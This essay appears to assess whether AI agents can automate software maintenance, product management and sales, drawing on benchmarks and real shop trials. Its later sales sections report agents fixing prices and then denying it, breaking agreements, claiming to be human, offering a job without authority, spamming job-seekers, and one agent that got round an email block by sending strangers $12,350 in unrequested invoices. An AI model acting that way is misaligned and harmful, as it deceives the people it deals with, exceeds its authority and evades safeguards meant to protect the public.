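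ITBench-AA tests another part of the job, diagnosing outages. The model gets the records of an incident, including alerts, error traces and system measurements, and must find the root cause. In one case, seven alerts reported high error rates because somebody had taken servers offline for maintenance. A model that misses any root cause gets no credit for the incident. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the top scorer at 46.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.8%, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.6%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

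Outages should be easier to turn into training tasks than the long-term quality of code. A developer can break a copy of a system on purpose, so the cause is known, and see within minutes whether a repair worked. But the developer has to think of the fault first, and serious outages often come from combinations of faults that nobody expected. Besides diagnosing the fault, an engineer may have to decide whether to restart a database at once and lose some orders, or keep customers waiting while she looks for a safer fix.

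### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain a project may reject a change even if it passes every test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

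After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

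Tests of newer models also find a gap, although they come from companies that sell coding agents or training data. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition gives no credit to a solution with any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Ehrenberg (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a solution rated "tasteful" 34.7% of the time on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel. Both benchmarks use difficult tasks, so these scores don't show how often maintainers would accept everyday changes.

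Maintainers' taste still matters because agents fail often enough that somebody will have to take over in the middle of an outage, and that person needs to understand the program quickly. Their taste could soon stop mattering if agents do all the later work and untidy code doesn't slow them down, since there would be little reason to pay for code that people enjoy reading. METR expects that standards may shift as agents write and review more code.

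### Agents in working companies

In the study of the mid-sized company that doubled its merged changes per developer, developers didn't later undo a larger share of changes. But the total number of changes had roughly tripled, so a constant share would still mean about three times as many to undo. This measure may also miss serious mistakes, because people undo a change only after noticing that something is wrong, and the most damaging mistakes in BOBA-Bench are the ones that nobody notices.

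Neither that study nor the benchmarks counted outages among real users. A better study would follow programs for a year or more and compare serious faults per customer before and after agents took over most of the changes. Faults per line of code would be misleading because agents write many more lines.

Wang and colleagues cite a collection of 13,000 real coding sessions. Agents wrote virtually all of the saved code in 37% of them.

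### How much coding skill carried over

Coding skill seems to carry over well to single changes. Agents complete 95% of BOBA-Bench's requests when each starts from sound code. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 98 larger pieces of work from seven projects, models scored over 80% when each piece was a separate task, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. They added features at a fairly steady rate but continued to break old ones.

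*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger drop for GPT-5.2, from 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 22.9% on tasks based on whole software releases. Those tasks are much bigger than a typical bug fix, though, so the result is weaker evidence about maintenance in particular.

Rankings on coding tests are a poor guide to rankings on maintenance. In February 2026, Willison noted that MiniMax M2.5 came third on SWE-bench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But in SWE-Milestone, when both models ran in the same agent software, MiniMax scored 17.6% and Opus 38.0%.

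Gains on separate coding tasks don't closely match gains on long projects either. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a rise from 51.4% to 56.7% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of separate coding tasks. On SWE-Milestone the score rose from 25.9% to 36.3%, about twice as many points. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, scored 13.5% on SWE-Milestone, while GPT-5.2 itself scored 23.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for separate coding tasks may not help with long projects.

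The number of steps a model takes may explain part of this. Opus 4.6 took nearly twice as many steps as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2-Codex took about a quarter fewer than GPT-5.2. But step count can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.3-Codex took fewer steps than either GPT-5.2 model and outperformed both.

Some of the apparent gap between coding and maintenance arises because the tests magnify small differences. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI's results by task length work out at about 97% for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BOBA-Bench, Opus 5 completed about half of the chains without a mistake and GPT-5.6 Sol a third. Success rates of 96.6% and 94.7% on each request would be enough to produce that difference. A model may therefore pull ahead in maintenance just by coding slightly more reliably, without a separate talent for maintenance. This supports the transfer version of the argument,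 because each small improvement in coding should bring a much larger one in how long an agent can work alone.

It doesn't explain why agents are so bad at spotting faults in finished code. They don't seem to have learned this skill well from practice at writing code.

### Training for maintenance

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from training on coding and how much from training on maintenance itself. Tencent uses FeatureArc's task-building system to guide the development of its Hunyuan models, but Wang and colleagues describe this as evaluation, not as a source of training tasks. Chen and colleagues noticed that models from the same company tend to favour either early or late gains on SWE-CI, and guess that this reflects how each company trains its models. Measuring a true transfer ratio would require knowing that a model had trained on coding alone.

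However, targeted training now looks feasible, at least for the parts of maintenance that tests can check. AI did much of the work of building these benchmarks from the public histories of real projects. For BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests, and models from three families checked them against the hidden tests. The same method could produce training tasks. It also partly solves the problem that harm from a decision may appear only months later, because an AI developer can replay several months of changes in a few hours and reward early decisions for how well later changes go. Models complete some chains of changes and fail others, which provides the mix of successes and failures that reinforcement learning needs.

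Long tasks are expensive to train on, though. One run through a SWE-Milestone project with Opus 4.6 cost about $88 on average. At the 64 attempts per task that Mechanize assumes, using one project in a training run would cost about $5,600, nearly 12 times Mechanize's figure of $480 per task. But the tests at each step would give the model more to learn from than a single final score.

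## Product management

A product manager chooses what to build, settles disputes between teams that want different things, and is responsible for the result. AI already does much of the paperwork. It is harder to tell whether AI can make the choices, because most tests leave them out.

Consider a firm that sells invoicing software to 2,000 small businesses. Some customers want to export their data to Excel, and others want to send invoices in foreign currencies. Product managers often rank such requests with a formula like this one:

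score = customers reached × benefit to each × confidence / weeks of work

| Feature | Customers reached | Benefit (1 to 3) | Confidence | Weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel export | 600 | 1 | 90% | 2 | 270 |
| Foreign currencies, for existing customers | 100 | 3 | 50% | 6 | 25 |
| Foreign currencies, to win exporters | 3,000 | 3 | 20% | 6 | 300 |

An agent can count the requests, estimate the work and do the arithmetic, and a person can check all of that. The agent can also write the specification for the chosen feature. But the choice depends on whether the firm wants to please its current customers or attract exporters, which can't be determined from the requests.

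The firm may never learn whether it chose well. Suppose it builds the Excel export and hopes that renewals will rise from 80% to 82%. To have a good chance of detecting such a small gain, it needs two groups of customers, one with the feature and one without, each of about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average renewal rate and d is the difference between the groups. The formula gives about 6,200 customers per group, three times the firm's total. With annual contracts, the test would also take a year, whereas a coding model can get 64 scored attempts at a task in an afternoon.

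### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm to test agents. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and the firm has internal sites for code (GitLab), documents (ownCloud), task tracking (Plane) and messages (RocketChat). A language model plays the agent's colleagues, using a short profile of each one's role and responsibilities.

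Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing the 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. Each task has several checkpoints worth a few points each. Most of the graders are simple programs, and a language model helps to grade the less structured work. The score for a task is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one example, the agent has to close a sprint, which is a short period of planned work:

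| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished items to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Tell the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
| Write and share a report | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 0 of 1 |

The agent earned half the points but didn't finish, so it scored 25%. It would have scored 44% with seven of the eight points and 100% with all eight. This is a sensible way to grade clerical work, because a sprint report has little value if nobody receives it.

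But the instructions for this task listed every step. The task is project management, which keeps agreed work on schedule. Product management starts earlier, with deciding what the work should be. Xu and colleagues left out creative tasks, such as thinking of new products, because they needed tasks that a program could grade. They suggest adding tasks with vaguer goals in the future.

### Why office work was harder than engineering

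Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the published results, completed 30% of the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, completed in each category.

| Type of work | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 39% | 43% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 38% | 30% |
| Human resources | 29 | 34% | 28% |
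| Data science | 14 | 14% | 14% |
| Administration | 15 | 13% | 13% |
| Finance | 12 | 8% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% |

The agents were much better at engineering than at finance or administration, even though most people would rather fill in a spreadsheet than set up a database server. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because AI developers have concentrated on coding and because companies keep their financial and administrative records private. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agents did about as well on personnel and project management tasks as on engineering, and companies keep those records private too.

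The software the agents had to use probably explains more. Gemini completed 41% of the tasks involving Plane but only 13% of those involving ownCloud, where the agent had to handle office documents through a text-based browser. A welcome message that a person would just close also hindered the agents.

Xu and colleagues also blame poor social skills. One agent asked a coworker whom it should meet next, got a name, and ended the task without contacting her. Another couldn't find the right person to ask, so it gave a different user that person's name. Such mistakes would be serious in a job that consists largely of talking to people. But Gemini completed 29% of the tasks that involved messaging, about the same as its overall rate, so dealing with coworkers doesn't seem to have been its main obstacle. The simulated coworkers were also easier to deal with than real ones. In one task, the agent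 persuaded a coworker to cut an equipment request to fit the budget. A real head of engineering whose project is about to lose its funding has more reason to resist.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the software by replacing the browser with direct commands. The average score across six models rose by 13.8 points when the agents received the right commands, and by 5.4 points when they had to search for them among more than 18,000. Even with direct commands, the best models failed almost completely on the hardest new tasks, such as repairing a broken application on Microsoft's cloud platform, often because they misdiagnosed the fault.

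In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed between 24% and 48% of 174 TheAgentCompany tasks, depending on which of five sets of tools it had. It cost about 60 cents per task, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had cost more than $4. The scores aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, because the researchers had repaired the simulated colleagues, who sometimes missed messages or ended conversations early. Still, GPT-5.5 with poor tools did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a year older, and this again suggests that access matters a lot.

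Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long professional tasks with checkable results, the best agent passes 46% of 122 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 43%.

Simulated companies may also make the work look easier than it is. TheAgentCompany's instructions often name the files the agent should open. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents in a company built around each task with agents in a company that already existed, where the useful documents were mixed in with the company's other documents. Agents did worse in the existing company on seven of eight tasks, by about eight percentage points on average. Out of 864 checks in each setting, they failed 175 in the existing company because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the company built around the task. If they had found the evidence equally often in both, they would have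 done about equally well.

The agents could apparently use the evidence once they had it, but a large part of a product manager's job is knowing where to look. For example, she may have to discover for herself that an old support conversation explains why customers are leaving.

### Choosing between proposals

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in 2025, comes closer to testing a manager's judgement. It contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. Some are managerial tasks, in which the model reads several technical proposals for the same job and passes if it picks the one the original manager chose.

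*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 44.9% of the managerial tasks and 26.2% of the coding tasks, and concludes that models tend to be better at evaluating proposals than at writing code. The scores are weak evidence for that, because a model can get a managerial task right by guessing. Guessing among four proposals would succeed 25% of the time, whereas a random program would almost never pass the tests for a coding task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so its scores are little evidence of what AI can do now.

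Before a manager compares proposals, somebody has noticed the problem, decided it was worth paying to fix, and collected the possible solutions. In the invoicing example, asking the model to compare proposals would be like asking it how to build the Excel export after the firm had decided to build it.

Using the manager's choice as the correct answer is also a problem because she may have picked the second-best proposal or a freelancer she knew. A model trained on her choices would learn to agree with her even when she was wrong, much as a sales model trained on old records would learn to ignore the small firms the sales team had ignored. OpenAI could check the coding tasks by running the software, but it couldn't see what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently.

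### Whether product decisions are the new bottleneck

If coding gets much faster and nothing else does, some other step should become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies. Many people in the industry think that step is deciding what to build. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, compares the change to the arrival of the typewriter, which he says made writing easier but left people struggling more with what to write. Elezea's *How AI is changing product management* (2026) cites Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, as saying that Claude Code writes 90–95% of its own code and that his team's bottleneck has moved to deciding what to build.

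Most of the other evidence comes from surveys by vendors. *AI is speeding up the wrong part of software* (Troy, 2026) describes a survey of about 350 engineers. They named requirements as the largest bottleneck, ahead of testing, code review and deployment, yet only 9% used AI to help write requirements. Troy runs Atono, which sells software for product teams.

The survey doesn't show that the bottleneck has moved, because it has no earlier figure for comparison and engineers complained about requirements long before they had AI. An unclear requirement is also a different problem from a bad choice of product. Troy's example is a specification that requires "bulk edit" but doesn't define what should happen if some of the edits fail. An agent could probably spot that gap and ask about it. If most of the delay comes from gaps like this, AI could remove that delay without deciding what to build.

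*On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026), the venture capital firm Madrona's survey of 49 product and engineering leaders, found three constraints: reviewing code, validating it and getting clear requirements. Code review is the best supported, because at the company that doubled its merged changes per developer, each reviewer also had about twice as much to review. Nobody seems to have measured how long teams that have finished their work wait for a product decision.

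The weaker claim that faster coding alone often disappoints has better support. In a survey of 309 product leaders this spring, 87.7% had adopted AI coding assistants and 85.4% used AI for product work, according to Product Institute's *The new bottleneck isn't building. It's deciding* (2026). But only just over a third said that AI had strengthened how their organisation operates, as Elezea reports. In McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, a quarter of senior respondents said that more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity, while 30% said productivity had fallen. Product Institute trains product managers and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising, so both benefit if firms believe that tools aren't enough. The productivity figures are also based on respondents' estimates, and people estimate productivity badly.

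### How the job has changed

Product Focus (2026), a training company, surveyed 677 product managers in 40 countries and found that 69% used AI frequently, up from 49% a year earlier. Almost all said it made them more productive, mainly by speeding up research, analysis and first drafts.

Elezea argues that writing documents by hand is therefore losing its value, while choosing problems and understanding customers matter more. Atlassian's *The future of product craft* describes a product manager at the software company who set up a system that produced in an afternoon the kind of customer insights that used to take two weeks. Atlassian attributes this to the manager's design of the system, not to better judgement by the AI.

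Atlassian also recommends starting with a rough prototype instead of a long document, so that users can react before the company commits to building anything. This could matter a good deal for automation, because some of the feedback would arrive a few days after the idea instead of a year after release. An agent could build ten versions of the invoicing screen and show each one to 50 customers. However, people often like a prototype and then don't pay for the product, so a model trained on their reactions might learn to make appealing prototypes rather than products people will buy.

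### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that progress in the lab will quickly lead to automation elsewhere. In a July 2026 keynote at ICML in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology, he said he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argued that no milestone in a lab "will suddenly put us all out of work."

In his account, better models, working products and early adoption lead to a fourth phase, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks this phase takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

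His main example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to learn that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, and to redesign factories, jobs and labour law accordingly. He expects attempts to substitute an AI agent directly for a human worker to disappoint in the same way.

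In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he objects more specifically to targeted training. He accepts that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but says it will often have to learn them "within real organizations doing real tasks". For example, the invoicing firm may know that one large customer copies its invoices by hand into a 20-year-old system and will leave if the layout changes. Someone building a simulated company would have no reason to include that customer.

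Reliability is another limit. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91% of the general tasks at least once but only 75% every time. Opus 4.6 solved 81% at least once and 71% every time. The newer model is more reliable, but the gap between occasional and consistent success has widened, mostly because Opus 4.8 can sometimes do tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do at all.

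Accountability may be a harder problem than reliability. When a product fails, someone has to explain the decision to customers and the board, and may lose their job over it. A manager who will take the blame for an agent's decisions has good reason to check them, and checking a product decision carefully can take nearly as long as making it.

### How the delay could shrink

Forecasters who expect faster change can answer that these delays depend partly on the technology. If automated researchers made targeted training cheap, a developer could train a model on one firm's records, software and habits, so the firm would have to change less to use it. Unlike electric motors, agents that could run a whole product might also set up rival companies by themselves. A new company staffed mainly by agents might avoid the reorganisation because it has no old way of working, and existing firms would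 then have to adapt as fast as these new competitors.

Progress on office tasks gives this reply some support. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of its tasks in March 2024 and 89% in June 2026. The share of tasks on which the agent did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% to 2.5%. At the latter rate, an agent that did 200 such tasks a week would still make about five harmful mistakes.

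Agents can also work alone for much longer than before. Google said in May that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) criticise the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, partly because Google hasn't released the code. But they accept that it adds to the evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for very long periods.

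They also point out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google hasn't explained how many attempts it took to produce. If people wrote most of the prompt, they had already made many of the product decisions before the agents started, and the $916.92 covers only the cost of building the system. An operating system is also a familiar product, with many public examples to copy.

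Narayanan's side has the better evidence about existing companies. The surveys have faults, but they cover firms that adopted AI quickly and haven't changed much as a result. His estimate of decades is less certain because it relies on past technologies. A factory owner had to buy new machines and often a new building, while a software firm can switch tools in a week. The other side lacks an example of an agent that has chosen what a real product should become and kept customers paying for it. Agents that run a small shop come closest, but a shop mostly sells things that somebody else designed.

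The delay will probably vary a lot between products. The invoicing firm needed 12,400 customers for its experiment but had only 2,000. An app with ten million users could run hundreds of such experiments at once and, if it measured clicks instead of annual renewals, get the results within days. An agent could learn a lot from them about where to put a button or which reminder to send. They could also teach it to win clicks in ways that reduce customers' trust, which takes much longer to measure. They would help little in deciding whether to enter a new market, because the company makes that decision only once.

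Narayanan also speculates that if agents can write large, reliable programs, companies may stop buying shared software and have agents build their own. A shop owner who wanted different invoices would ask an agent for them, and nobody would need to rank her request against other customers' requests. Much of product management would then disappear, even if no AI had learned to do it.

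## Sales and running a business

Whatever a software firm decides to build, it still has to find people who will pay for it. Take the accounting-software firm from the section on training tasks, which got 1,000 enquiries last year and made 40 sales. Its sales staff do at least five kinds of work:

| Part of the job | What the firm can count within days | What it learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding prospects | Replies and meetings | Whether those prospects buy |
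| Answering questions | Answers that match the product's documentation | Whether the customer believed them |
| Persuading | Requests for a trial or a quote | Whether the customer's colleagues agree |
| Negotiating | The price and terms | Whether the firm makes money on them |
| Keeping the customer | Complaints dealt with | Whether the customer renews |

The results in the last column take longer to arrive and also depend on trust. A customer that moves its accounts to new software will rely on the seller for years, and may talk to the sales staff for months before signing. The seller also needs authority to commit the firm. If an agent offers 20% off for three years, the firm has to honour the offer or risk losing the customer, so somebody must decide what the agent may offer.

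### Working with customer records

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the office work involved in sales. The researchers work at Salesforce, whose software many sales teams use to keep track of customers. They filled a working copy of that software with records for two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. Most of the professionals they recruited to try it rated it as realistic.

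The benchmark has 19 kinds of task across sales, customer service and price quotes. An agent might have to spot a quote for a combination of products that the company doesn't allow, or check whether a prospect meets the company's criteria. A program checks most answers against stored ones.

In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays a user who gives the details bit by bit, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. These are its success rates at the company that sells to businesses:

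| Skill | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Following a set procedure | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| Querying the database and calculating | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Checking against company policy | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| Finding information in documents and calls | 34.7% | 20.7% |
| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% |

At the consumer company, the agent's average fell further, from 58.3% to 30.0%. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failed conversations and found that the agent hadn't collected all the information it needed in nine, while the simulated user was at fault in only one. Models that asked more questions tended to do better. This matters for sales because customers rarely begin by listing everything the seller needs to know.

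These scores are for models available in spring 2025. The best agents have since improved a great deal on other office tasks, such as those in WorkBench, so current models would probably score much higher here too.

The researchers also had users ask for things an agent shouldn't reveal, such as another customer's email address or an unpublished pricing rule. Under ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. Telling the agents to decline such requests raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate to 24% in the single-turn version, but its success rate on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but GPT-4o mini refused 63% of the time when told to decline and did no worse at its tasks. However, it was completing only 8.5% of them to begin with.

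A firm can prevent some leaks by keeping other customers' records out of the agent's reach. That won't work in a negotiation, where the agent may need to know the lowest price the firm will accept and has to keep it secret.

### Persuasion in one conversation

All of CRMArena-Pro's tasks involve handling information, and none requires the agent to change a customer's mind. AI may already do that better than people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

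The donations are the more relevant result for sales because donors had to part with money, not just tell a researcher that they had changed their minds. The result is good evidence that an inability to persuade won't be what stops AI from selling.

But a donor can decide alone and on the spot, while a business choosing accounting software may need its finance director and IT staff to agree, and they will probably want to try the product with their own accounts. Somebody also has to get their attention first, whereas people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. And a seller can win an argument by promising a feature that doesn't exist. That looks like success in a single conversation, but the customer will find out within weeks and may want a refund.

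### A shop in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius and had to deal with the same customers for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, provided the equipment.

For the first phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to potential customers on Slack. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

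In the second phase, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, a web browser, a tool for collecting payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and the business rarely had a losing week.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

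Adding a second agent as manager helped less. The agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which gave away revenue in another form. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A firm that wants a check on its sales agent's promises should therefore probably use a person or a fixed rule rather than another agent running on the same model.

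Most of the remaining mistakes involved making commitments for the business. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper.

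It's hard to tell what made the shop profitable, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff also got tired of pressing for discounts. Customers who hadn't tired of it could still ruin the business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when Wall Street Journal journalists tried their own machine, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

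Still, Anthropic never trained a model specifically to run a shop. The improvement came from better general models and better tools, which gives some support to the transfer version of the argument. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the shop had been doing so well after six months that it was getting boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and the business was small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 across seven machines at various companies, which people were paid to restock.

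### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. These were some of the leading results in September 2026:

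| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

The best models keep working steadily all year and get good prices from suppliers. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Astra earned roughly a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though progress on benchmarks often isn't linear.

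Simulated profit may be a poor guide to real profit because the simulation uses formulas to calculate sales from things like the price, the weather and the day of the week. If cans cost $1 each and the simulated machine sells 60 − 15 × price of them a day, the most profitable price is $2.50. But if real customers care more about price and buy 60 − 20 × price cans a day, the best price is $2, and charging $2.50 earns a quarter less profit.

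An agent that watched its real sales could correct that mistake within weeks. Preparing it for things the simulation leaves out is harder. One of Anthropic's employees claimed, without evidence, that their whole department had voted to call the chief executive "Big Dawg". The simulated customers can ask for refunds, but they won't make claims like that. The simulation also gives the machine a fixed spot on a San Francisco street, so the agent never has to find its customers.

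The simulation can also reward behaviour that would get a real firm into trouble. In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to fix prices, directed rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In a contest this summer, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real firm could face prosecution for fixing prices, and would find it harder to attract new partners if it lied to existing ones. Unless the simulation includes those consequences, a higher score may partly reflect a greater willingness to cheat.

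CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, is closer to running a software company. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, agents run an invented subscription firm for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, buy advertising, pay for research and negotiate with large clients over several rounds. They have to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations and complaints.

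Most models bankrupted the company they ran in CEO-Bench, a simulation of a software business, and a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all of them. The rules faced the same market, so the models' decisions must have made the company's position worse. A simulation doesn't show that real software firms run by AI would fail in the same way, but the result fits the idea that agents do worse when costs come immediately and benefits come weeks later.

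### Finding customers in the real world

Anthropic's shop had customers from the first day, because staff walked past it. Businesses that had to attract strangers have done much worse.

Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco this year, managed by a Claude agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees. It chose the stock, interviewed job applicants and hired painters. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. The shop had lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September account from SFGate, which described the shop as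 having no customers and losing money fast.

The founders say they opened the shop to learn what agents can do, not to make money from retail. A new gift shop with that rent could easily lose money under a human manager too. But Luna had the authority and the budget to change what the shop sold, and apparently didn't find anything that enough people wanted.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Of the 15 businesses listed, ten had made no sales. The other five had made 12 sales between them, and all 15 had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. Judging by their names, the businesses offered products such as funeral programmes, translations and messages from Santa. An agent can evidently set up a website and a product for very little money. Even if most of these businesses fail, trying hundreds of them might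 still be profitable if an occasional success earns enough to cover the rest.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and a bank account, and told it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Together the models sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites, but they earned nothing from customers.

Some of the models behaved much worse than a struggling salesperson normally would. Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work, and sent them repeated offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code. When its email provider blocked it for sending too much, it sent invoices through a payment company instead, billing strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered.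 In its reasoning, it described this as "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped the run.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more restrained. It offered to repair web pages that weren't attracting buyers, and sent 20 messages without getting a reply.

If each of the 2,797 emails had had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a sale, the agents would have had a 94% chance of making at least one, assuming the emails were independent (many went to the same people). So mass emailing seems nearly worthless, at least for an unknown business in its first three days. Human spammers don't get many sales per email either, and an agent working for an established firm would have a known product and people who had already asked about it.

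None of these trials had a comparison group. A person with $300 and three days might also have earned nothing. A firm could learn much more by randomly assigning its enquiries to AI agents or human staff and comparing how many customers in each group paid and how many renewed a year later. It would also need to count complaints, since an agent could win more sales in the first month with tactics that annoy the people who don't buy.

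Taken with Project Vend, the trials suggest that agents are better at serving customers who come to them than at finding new ones. Such agents would still be useful to a firm with plenty of enquiries. But if AI makes software much cheaper to write, more firms will compete for the same buyers, and getting their attention may be the harder part of selling.

### Sales records as training data

Most firms that sell to other businesses already record their emails, calls and sales. These records include both what the salesperson did and whether the customer bought, so they look like good material for targeted training. But whether any one customer buys is weak evidence of how well the salesperson sold.

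Suppose that of every 100 people who enquire about the accounting software, three would buy it whatever the agent wrote, and one more would buy it only if the agent wrote a good email. Reinforcement learning that rewarded sales would reward four emails, three of which made no difference. It would also penalize every good email to somebody who had no budget this year.

A small firm has too few customers for luck to average out. Checking whether a new approach had raised sales from 4% to 5% of enquiries would take about 6,900 enquiries in each of two groups, by the formula used for the invoicing firm's experiment. The accounting firm gets 1,000 enquiries a year, so it would need almost 14 years.

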